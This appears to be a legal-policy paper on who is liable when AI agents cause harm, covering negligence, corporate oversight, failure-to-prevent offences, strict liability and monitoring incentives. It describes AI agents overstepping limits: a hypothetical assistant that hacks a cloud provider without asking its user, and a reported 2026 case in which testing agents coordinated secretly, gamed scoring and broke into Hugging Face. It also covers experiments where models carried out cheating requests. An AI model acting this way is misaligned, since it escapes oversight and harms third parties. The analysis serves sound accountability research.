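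The standard also depends on who the defendant is. For an agent sold to the general public, members of the Singapore group proposed a "reasonable non-technical user" standard, and the group questioned whether that user should have to watch the agent constantly. A court will probably demand more of a company that runs hundreds of subagents.

Some US courts add a derivative element to negligent supervision. In *Schoff v Combined Insurance* (1999), Iowa's Supreme Court held that an employer is liable for it only if the employee's own conduct was actionable. If courts applied that rule to subagents, defendants could again object that software can't commit a wrong. A claimant can avoid that objection by pleading ordinary negligence in the use of a machine, which doesn't require the machine itself to have committed a tort. For example, someone who parks a lorry on a hill without setting the handbrake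 is liable for the crash.

Causation is harder to establish. In the Singapore group's main hypothetical, Alice tells her assistant agent to ask her before it does anything high-impact. One night the agent needs her details to book a popular class, but the cloud company that stores them is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the company, causing more downtime and exposing other customers' data. According to its logged reasoning, it knew it should ask Alice but decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up. If the log is accurate, a better prompt would have made no difference, so any carelessness in Alice's wording did not cause the loss. IMDA warns, though, that logged reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted.

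Another problem for the rival in the price-list case is that its loss is purely economic, since the login damaged nothing and injured nobody. Courts in England and most US states seldom allow negligence claims for such losses unless the parties had a special relationship. A careless manager may therefore not be liable to the rival in negligence, and the rival would need a different claim, such as misuse of confidential information.

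### When nobody could predict the exact harm

A defendant may be liable even if nobody could have predicted how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy played with a lamp, which fell into the hole and exploded, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

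The Singapore group separated three things a person might foresee. Foreseeing a *risk* of harm helps to establish a duty of care, and foreseeing the *type* of harm determines which losses the claimant can recover. The *manner* in which the harm happens generally doesn't have to be foreseeable. In one example from the paper, a company deploys a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that the agent might cause financial losses, for instance by trading badly.

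As that example shows, much depends on how the harm is described. "Financial loss" covers almost anything an agent might do to a business, while "loss through theft from other accounts" covers very little. English judges have sometimes preferred the narrower description. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted a minute or two later. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the injured man lost.

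Foreseeability is better judged separately for each kind of misbehaviour, which becomes foreseeable as people report it. In the spring of 2026, the group thought it arguable that a hack by Alice's assistant was an abnormal escalation from booking classes. After what happened that July, a company that tests hacking agents would struggle to argue that a break-in was an abnormal escalation. Some members of the group made a broader argument, that everyone now knows agents act unpredictably, so anyone who uses one has foreseen whatever it might do. Taken literally, this would make every user liable for every kind of harm, and the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit liability.

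Even when harm is foreseeable, a defendant is liable only if it owed the victim a duty, and the Singapore group doubted that a company providing an agent owes one to the whole world. *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) offers a possible limit. Seven young offenders working on an island in Poole Harbour escaped one night, allegedly while the three officers supervising them were in bed, and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty because the officers had control over the boys and nearby boats were the obvious things for them to take or damage. It is much less clear who counts as nearby when an AI agent has internet access.

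### Directors, officers and brokers

Company law has its own rules on failing to supervise. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance. *Stone v Ritter* (2006) confirmed that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set these up and then consciously failed to monitor them. Lawyers call these suits "derivative" because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, but the directors' accountability is standalone because it rests on their own bad faith.

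The *Caremark* judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. It has become somewhat easier since *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), in which Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, which was central to the business. Still, in 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim over a hack of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the directors had not let the company itself break the law. In 2023, the court extended the duty to officers in a case about McDonald's. Any damages in such a suit go to the company, so the rule does not directly help outsiders.

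The responsible corporate officer doctrine is harsher and applies to individuals. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He had asked about the problem, and a colleague had told him that the local manager was dealing with it. In *United States v Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the federal food and drug law because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and didn't. His fine was only $250, but the doctrine can also lead to prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, reasoning that they were being held liable for their own failure, not for what others had done.

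The doctrine requires proof that the company committed a violation, but not that anyone had a guilty mind or which worker was at fault. It would therefore suit a delegation chain in which no one can tell which subagent went wrong. An officer can escape liability by showing that preventing the violation was impossible. However, courts have mainly applied the doctrine to statutes that protect public health and safety, and it is harsh enough that a legislature should think carefully before extending it to every business that uses agents.

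The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, comes closest to a rule for supervising software. Brokers with direct access to a stock exchange must have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks, including controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. A broker that lacks these controls violates the rule even if no harm results.

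The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large US broker. By 1 August 2012, Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but the eighth still contained an old function. While handling 212 customer orders that day, the system sent millions of orders of its own and made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC didn't have to decide whether the software had done wrong or whether anyone could have predicted that particular failure.

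### Failure to prevent

The UK has created offences that combine the two designs. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation is guilty if a person "associated" with it bribes somebody to win business for it. The organisation has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added a similar offence for fraud, which applies only to large organisations and has been in force since 1 September 2025. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

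Each offence is derivative in that it requires an associate's crime, however poor the organisation's procedures, and standalone in that an organisation with good procedures is not guilty even if the crime took place. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any director knew about the crime. The organisation has to prove its defence, which is a strong reason to keep records of its precautions.

An AI agent that negotiates sales for a company performs services on its behalf in the everyday sense, which is the main test for an associated person in both Acts. But under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" in an English statute includes companies and other bodies of people, and nothing in either Act extends it to software. Even if a court accepted that an AI agent could be a person, the agent would have to commit the underlying offence, and fraud requires dishonesty. The Fraud Act 2006 recognises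 that someone can make a false representation to a machine, but it has no matching provision for false representations that a machine makes by itself.

Suppose a company's AI sales agent invents safety certificates to close deals. If a human employee had done this dishonestly, the company would need to show that it had reasonable procedures, but it doesn't have to for an AI agent unless a human who works for the company knew about the fake certificates and dishonestly let the sales continue. A company could therefore reduce its legal exposure by replacing its sales staff with software, which Parliament can't have intended.

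Parliament could extend the definition to AI systems whose acts "would be an offence if a person did them". But if prosecutors still had to prove dishonesty, the court would again have to look for a state of mind in software, and dropping that requirement might turn every mistaken statement by a chatbot into fraud. Following the market access rule would be simpler. A statute could require firms that deploy agents in risky settings to have specific controls, and penalise firms that lack them even if no associate has committed a crime.

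### Is a commander guilty of the soldiers' crimes?

International criminal law has the same mixture, and judges have argued for decades about which half matters more. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, and if the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The test of knowledge is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

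On one view, the commander is a party to the subordinates' crime. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible "for crimes" that their forces commit, and courts convict them of those crimes. In 2016, the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of murder, rape and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic, although he had not ordered any of it.

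The other view is that the commander is guilty of a separate failure. The appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote in *Krnojelac* (2003) that an accused superior "is not charged with the crimes of his subordinates" but with failing to exercise control. The duty to punish supports this reading. A commander who learns of a massacre the next day and does nothing can't have caused it, so it seems odd to convict that commander of the massacre. But Article 28 requires the crimes to be a "result" of the failure, which makes the failure seem more like taking part in them.

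The choice affects both the crime a commander is convicted of and the sentence. If commanders are treated as parties to their subordinates' crimes, a careless officer can be convicted of murder without wanting anyone to die. If failure to supervise is a separate offence, the punishment can match the carelessness, but victims may feel that the court has treated a massacre as an administrative lapse. Under German law, a commander who knowingly lets a crime happen faces the same punishment as the offender, while one who negligently fails to supervise faces at most three years in prison.

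The separate-failure view seems the better model for people who direct AI agents, because it ties the punishment to what the person did. It still requires crimes by subordinates, so the objection that software cannot commit crimes still applies. In 2018, the appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a remote commander could do about troops in a foreign country. Someone who directs subagents several steps down the chain could make the same argument, though stopping a program is usually easier than disciplining an army.

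### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet and apart from one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of these agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 later took part in the attack. A mistake in the test had made some of the exercises impossible, and many of the agents given these looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in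 anyway.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts that the company supplied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The numbers are therefore estimates, but the legal analysis is the same whether 600 or 800 agents took part.

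The way the agents organised themselves matters more. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this one. In effect, it had made itself an orchestrator, with no person giving instructions at the top of the delegation chain. Under the authority rules for human agents, OpenAI would have a good argument that it authorised none of these assignments. A negligence claim avoids this problem because it concerns how OpenAI set up and monitored the tests.

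The evidence on that point is bad for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. One was an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report also states that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. B in Hand's formula was low because OpenAI had already built the precaution.

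OpenAI could answer that testers sometimes have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and that warnings look clearer in hindsight. The first argument justifies letting a model attempt dangerous things inside the test, but it is a much weaker reason for not monitoring whether the model has left it. The facts of *Dorset Yacht* are close to these, because the supervisors there had control and weren't watching, but Hugging Face would still have to show that it was near enough to the danger for OpenAI to owe it a duty.

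The other rules would run into different obstacles:

| Rule | What it would require in this case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| *Caremark* | Directors who set up no reporting on containment, or consciously ignored warnings | A warning that staff missed doesn't prove bad faith by the board |
| *Park* | A violation of a suitable public-safety statute, and an officer with power to prevent it | Courts have mainly applied the doctrine to fields such as food and drugs |
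| Market access rule | Missing or inadequate controls on the agents | The rule binds only brokers and dealers |
| UK failure-to-prevent offences | A listed crime by an associated person | Software is not a person, and hacking is not bribery or fraud |
| Command responsibility | International crimes by subordinates | Agents are not soldiers, and the hack was not a war crime |

A version of the market access rule for AI testing would have been the easiest to apply. The alert of 27 June is the same sort of evidence as Knight's 97 unread emails, and a regulator could have acted on it alone, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

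### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

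The state is relying on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety misled the public. The state also argues that the company's dangerous practices make it a public nuisance, which California defines as a nuisance that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants an order against the unfair practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

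These claims are largely standalone. A court can decide whether OpenAI tested models recklessly or misled the public without deciding whether any agent committed a crime. The main exception is the ban on "unlawful" practices, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of another law. If the state relied on a hacking statute, it would have to connect the agents' acts to the company.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology took that route in an earlier suit, filed against OpenAI on 29 September. It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit is suing under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses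 a computer system or causes someone to access it. The nonprofit relies on AB 316, the California law that bars the defence that AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The word "knowingly" is the weak point in that claim. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The agents' transcripts show that they recognised they were exceeding their tasks, but this supports the claim only if a court treats the agents' knowledge as the company's, which AB 316 doesn't require. Most of the argument in the state's suit avoids this problem because it needs only what OpenAI knew about its models and test environment before the attack.

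OpenAI has replied to the state that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further misconduct by its models. The point about other labs could weaken its legal defence, because the harm was easier to foresee if every lab knew of the problem. Common practice is also not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs had none.

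The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it didn't think nuisance law should govern the sale of lawful products. That objection is less relevant to OpenAI, whose tests are its own activity rather than a product it sold. The attack is over, though, so the state has to show a continuing danger. Bonta calls it "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). How much that helps the state depends on how many of the incidents threatened anyone outside the company.

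### Liability without fault

An agent can do harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The Singapore group thought this was possible in Alice's case, because she had told the agent to ask first, and the developer and provider might have tested it properly. Under negligence law, the cloud company and its customers would then bear their own losses. Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases involving agents, but the group also considered strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm without proof of fault.

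Strict liability applies without a wrong by an agent or a careless instruction, so it would cover a case where hundreds of subagents together overload a rival's website. The group discussed making several parties liable, such as the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the business that deployed it. A victim could claim from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves afterwards. Dividing it could take years of technical argument, so a legislature might name one party to pay first, which would spare victims from working out which part of an opaque system had failed. Choosing that party would be difficult.

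Some members feared that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market. They also argued that strict liability treats a developer who invests in safety like one who doesn't, and that users who pay no damages have less reason to be careful. The argument about developers is weaker than it looks, because a careful developer should have fewer accidents and so pay less overall, even if its care doesn't reduce its liability in any particular case. The argument about users is a good reason not to exempt them from liability altogether.

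The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a form of strict liability in English law, seems to fit the Hugging Face attack. It makes a landowner who keeps something dangerous on the land liable if it escapes and does damage. Some of the group found this a useful analogy for agents, while others hesitated to call AI a dangerous thing. Since 1994 the rule has also required that the type of damage be foreseeable, and it still concerns land. The US equivalent, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, covers only physical harm, which an intrusion into a company's servers may not cause.

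The group's compromises include limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, capping the amount, and limiting liability by proximity, for example to "one-hop" or "two-hop" losses. A hop limit would be easy to abuse in a delegation chain. If a company were liable only for agents one hop below it, it could add another orchestrator in between and pay nothing. A cap on the amount avoids this loophole and would make the risk easier to insure.

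The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules compensate only natural persons, so they could help a customer whose personal files an agent destroyed, but not the cloud company in Alice's case or Hugging Face.

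## How each design changes what people instruct and monitor

Liability rules affect what people do before anything goes wrong. A sales manager who must answer for whatever the agents do has a reason to restrict and watch them, while one who must answer only for the instruction has a reason to word it carefully or leave out anything that could be held against them. No published experiment seems to have varied the legal rule and recorded what people told their AI agents. The best evidence comes from experiments on cheating and blame, and from economic models of liability.

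### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments, many based on a game in which a participant sees ten die rolls on a screen and reports each one. The participant earns one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, and can therefore earn more by reporting lower rolls as sixes.

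In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it. One group gave the program explicit rules for which number to report for each roll. Another chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, partly inflated or all sixes. A third group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people chose whether to use the program. About half did, and they behaved in almost the same way.

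| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. People can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie, which they would have to do if they wrote a rule.

The 15 per cent figure may exaggerate how much vagueness encourages cheating. Participants with the dial counted as honest only if they set it to the "maximize accuracy" end, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, and the dial results held when they relabelled its ends, so vagueness does seem to encourage cheating.

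In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent, and about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating. What people asked of humans did not clearly differ from what they asked of machines, but the human and AI agents behaved very differently. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent.

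The fourth study replaced the die with a tax return, where undeclared income meant less money for the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60 per cent of the requests for full cheating. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, although they lost money by refusing. This time, people also asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans, wanting an AI agent to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average and a human agent 85.0 per cent.

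In the experiments, the sums were tiny, nobody risked a lawsuit, and each instruction went to a single agent. All four models are now old, and current ones might refuse more often. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with the models of late 2026. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people delegate more, and calls for research on how to control it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a different effect, in which people's preferences stay fixed during an interaction but AI changes which actions are possible and the payoffs of those actions. Neither paper directly tests the original results.

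Other experiments suggest that delegation doesn't generally make people selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation increased prosocial behavior in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when a partner had chosen to delegate to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. These games tested cooperation rather than lying, so they don't contradict the die-roll results, but they do limit how far those results generalize.

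### Moving the blame

People also use human intermediaries to avoid responsibility. In three laboratory experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had participants either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Participants tended to hire the agents who gave least.

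When Köbis and colleagues showed people the past reports of several agents, people preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A person can therefore get a dishonest result without giving a dishonest instruction, by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty. An offence that covers only instructions would not cover that choice, but a claim for negligent selection might.

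Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much blame people can avoid by delegating. In groups of four, a chooser could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and a deputy and 1 each to the other two. The chooser could also let the deputy decide. One of the other two could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

In the main version, with 144 students in Zurich, choosers who picked the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When the deputy picked it, the chooser lost only 1.31 points and the deputy lost 3.96. When nobody could punish them, 17 per cent of choosers delegated, compared with 56 per cent when somebody could. Delegating was the most profitable choice. When other students played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second, and the punishers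 did not become stricter with people who delegated.

In another version, the chooser could delegate only to a die. Choosers lost 2.98 points if the die produced the unfair split and 4.64 points if they chose it themselves. People who delegate to software may therefore avoid some blame, but probably less than if they delegated to a human, unless others come to see AI agents as colleagues.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose measuring each person's responsibility for a bad outcome by how much their action raised its probability, a measure that can be applied to AI agents. In their main version, the unfair split happened in about 39 per cent of groups. Its probability was 40 per cent once a chooser had delegated. Delegating hardly changed the probability, so under this measure nearly all the responsibility falls on the deputy.

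By contrast, if an obedient model carries out 98 per cent of requests to cheat, a request makes cheating almost certain, so the person who made it is almost entirely responsible. A vague instruction raises the probability of cheating by less. The person's responsibility then depends on whether the AI agent counts as a person or as chance, because chance cannot bear responsibility under this measure.

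### Does it pay to be vague?

Derivative accountability gives people little reason to write vague instructions. An employer's vicarious liability doesn't depend on how the employer worded the order, and a broad instruction tends to widen an agent's implied authority. If courts applied these rules to subagents, a manager who typed "get the prices" would be as liable for the subagent's login as a manager who ordered it.

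An offence that requires intention has the opposite effect, because it usually doesn't cover a manager who types "I don't care how" and sees a break-in only as a risk. Results from the dial in the die-roll game suggest that many people would give vague instructions like this. The offence might therefore lead some managers to replace explicit orders with vague ones, which would not help the victims much. Negligence law can cover some of these cases because a court can treat the vagueness itself as careless.

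Standalone accountability could also encourage empty caution, because companies would add "obey the law" to every instruction if courts looked only at the wording. Köbis and colleagues tested how well three such additions work: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting it. They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

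In the die-roll game, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of these messages. The other three models still mostly cheated unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's request. (In the tax task, milder messages in that position also worked for every model except Llama.) A court should therefore give more credit for "do not log in to the dealer portal" than for a general request to act legally, at least if the ban reaches the subagent that does the work.

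### Sanctions for harm and sanctions for acts

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies enforcement methods by the type of sanction, when the law intervenes and who enforces it. Timing is especially important for delegation chains. A harm-based sanction applies only if harm occurs, while an act-based sanction applies to risky or wrongful conduct even if it causes no harm.

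This distinction only partly matches the one between derivative and standalone accountability. Derivative accountability arises only after an agent commits a wrong, and in a civil case usually only after a loss as well. Standalone accountability can be act-based, as with the offence of solicitation or the rule that brokers must have controls on their trading systems. A negligence claim is also standalone, because the court judges the defendant's own conduct, but it is harm-based.

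Garoupa and Obidzinski explain in *The Scope of Punishment* that both kinds of sanction can deter equally well in a simple model. Suppose one careless instruction in a hundred causes £1,000,000 of harm. The law could make the person whose instruction caused the harm pay £1,000,000, or it could fine people £10,000 for every careless instruction. Either way, a careless instruction costs the person who gave it £10,000 on average, but the act-based sanction punishes many more people, each less severely.

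The two are no longer equal if the careless person owns only £50,000. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything then costs that person £500 on average, whereas the £10,000 fine still costs £10,000. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists this inability to pay as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation. The others are the chance that nobody will sue, administrative costs, and whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk. Long delegation chains favour act-based rules in one respect, because the victim may never find out who gave the instruction. But the company running the agents probably knows more than a regulator about which instructions are dangerous, which favours liability for harm.

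### Why a company may choose not to look

Arlen and Kraakman (1997) showed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that strict vicarious liability, which makes a company liable for whatever its agents do, can discourage it from monitoring them. Monitoring deters some misconduct, but it also produces evidence of the misconduct that still happens. If that evidence adds more to the company's expected liability than deterrence removes, the company saves money by not monitoring.

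In one example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government detects one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the government detects half of the offences, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

Companies have good reason to worry that their own records will be used against them. Arlen and Kraakman describe how US investigators used the trading records of Princeton Newport, an investment firm, to find a possible illegal trade by an employee, and later obtained evidence against the firm from its documents and taped phone calls. Similarly, the monitoring alert that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack is now evidence against OpenAI, which a company without such a tool would not have created.

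The same problem can arise with AI agents. Suppose a company runs agents that could cause £1,000,000 of harm. Monitoring costs £5,000 and reduces the chance of harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, because staff can stop the agents in time. But it also creates evidence. If harm occurs, that evidence raises the chance that a court holds the company liable from 30 per cent to 90 per cent.

Without monitoring, the company expects to pay 2% × 30% × £1,000,000 = £6,000 in damages. With monitoring, it expects to pay 1% × 90% × £1,000,000 = £9,000 in damages, plus £5,000 for the monitoring, or £14,000. It therefore doesn't monitor, and wouldn't even if monitoring were free, because its expected damages would still rise by £3,000. But monitoring would prevent £10,000 of expected harm at a cost of £5,000, so the company's choice leaves society £5,000 worse off.

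The table compares this result with four other rules.

| Rule | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Does the company monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the harm | £6,000 | £14,000 | No |
| Strict liability with triple damages | £18,000 | £32,000 | No |
| Strict liability, with missing records presumed to count against the company | £18,000 | £14,000 | Yes |
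| Liability only if the company failed to monitor | £6,000 | £5,000 | Yes |
| £3,000,000 penalty without monitoring, about £1,110,000 with it | £18,000 | £15,000 | Yes |

A presumption about missing records works because it removes the company's gain from keeping none. If a court holds the company liable 90 per cent of the time with or without records, not monitoring costs it an average of 2% × 90% × £1,000,000 = £18,000. This is less than the £20,000 of harm that the unmonitored agents cause on average, so the presumption does not make the company pay too much in this example.

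A duty to monitor is a standalone rule, and it works here because a company that fulfils the duty isn't liable. But the company gains only £1,000 by complying. If monitoring cost £7,000, the company would ignore the duty, even though monitoring would still be worthwhile for society. Arlen and Kraakman also point out that a company that fulfils its duty pays nothing for the £10,000 of harm its agents still cause on average, so it has too little reason to limit how many agents it runs.

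For this reason, they recommend a composite rule for many situations. A company that fulfils its duties pays a reduced penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. In this example, that is £1,000,000 ÷ 90%, or about £1,110,000. The company then expects to pay £10,000 for harm and £5,000 for monitoring, which equals the cost to society. The penalty for a company that doesn't monitor has to exceed £2,500,000, as the £3,000,000 in the table does, to make monitoring the cheaper choice.

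Since 1991, the US federal sentencing guidelines for organisations have given companies some credit for compliance by reducing their penalties. *Organizational Misconduct* describes a broader shift from strict vicarious liability towards liability for lack of care. This credit may lead companies to set up monitoring that looks good in court but doesn't find much. Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines did too little to encourage monitoring, investigation and reporting.

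The monitoring problem may be smaller for AI agents than for employees. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a human. If the agents' software keeps an execution log by default, a court may find the company liable even if nobody there read it. In the example, the company would start monitoring once the chance of liability without monitoring exceeded 70 per cent.

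Strict liability also works better for restrictions than for monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that detect misconduct from measures that only make it harder. If the sales manager's company stops subagents from submitting passwords, it reduces the chance of a break-in without creating evidence against itself. Suppose this also cuts the chance of harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The company's expected damages fall from £6,000 to £3,000, so it would pay up to £3,000 for the restriction. This is too little, because the restriction prevents £10,000 of harm. Higher damages would correct this but make the monitoring problem worse.

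### People who cannot pay, and their insurers

A defendant who cannot pay a judgment in full is "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) analysed this problem for people and firms in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In a later model, Shavell (2005) shows that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause engage in risky activities too often and take too little care. Someone with very little money can use AI agents to start thousands of searches or transactions, so the possible harm can far exceed the person's savings.

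Derivative accountability partly solves this problem by passing liability up the chain to someone who may have assets. But it doesn't help the victim if the person at the top is a student with an overdraft. The student also won't take much more care when the possible damages rise from £1,000,000 to £5,000,000, because they couldn't pay either amount.

Other defendants could pay but are never found. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from insolvency in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. Limited assets cap what a defendant pays, whereas a constant chance of escaping reduces the expected payment by the same proportion whatever the damages are. Higher damages can therefore make up for a constant chance of escaping, but they cannot raise the payment above the defendant's assets.

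One remedy is a minimum asset requirement, which bars people from an activity unless they could pay for the harm it might cause. For AI agents, this would exclude most private users and small businesses, including many whose agents do something useful and nearly harmless. A legislature could limit the requirement to dangerous uses, or make developers share the liability. Gabison and Xian mention the theory that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Users may be unable to detect a defect in an agent or change how it works. In that case, making them liable only discourages them from using it.

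Compulsory insurance would let people without much money use agents while making sure that victims could collect. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, considers the worry that insurance weakens the law's deterrent effect. The usual reply is that insurers can charge careful customers less, but an insurer pays only for the harm its customer is liable for. In the worked example, a fair premium would be £6,000 for the company that didn't monitor and £9,000 for the one that did, so insurance would preserve the incentive not to monitor. If missing records counted against the company, the premium would be £18,000 without monitoring and still £9,000 with it. A legislature should therefore correct the liability rule before making insurance compulsory.

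*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses two further options for harm by AI agents. One is to give companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This would remove their reason to avoid monitoring, but victims would need another source of compensation. The other is a no-fault fund, which could pay victims quickly even if nobody could identify who gave the instructions. The fund would encourage care only if careless companies had to pay more into it.

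### When rules about instructions deter too much

An act-based rule applies to every prohibited instruction, including the many that never hurt anyone. Suppose vague instructions cause £50 of harm each on average, because a few of them lead to costly break-ins. If a regulator fined people £500 for each vague instruction, a manager would give up a search worth £300 to the business to avoid the fine, even though the expected harm was only £50.

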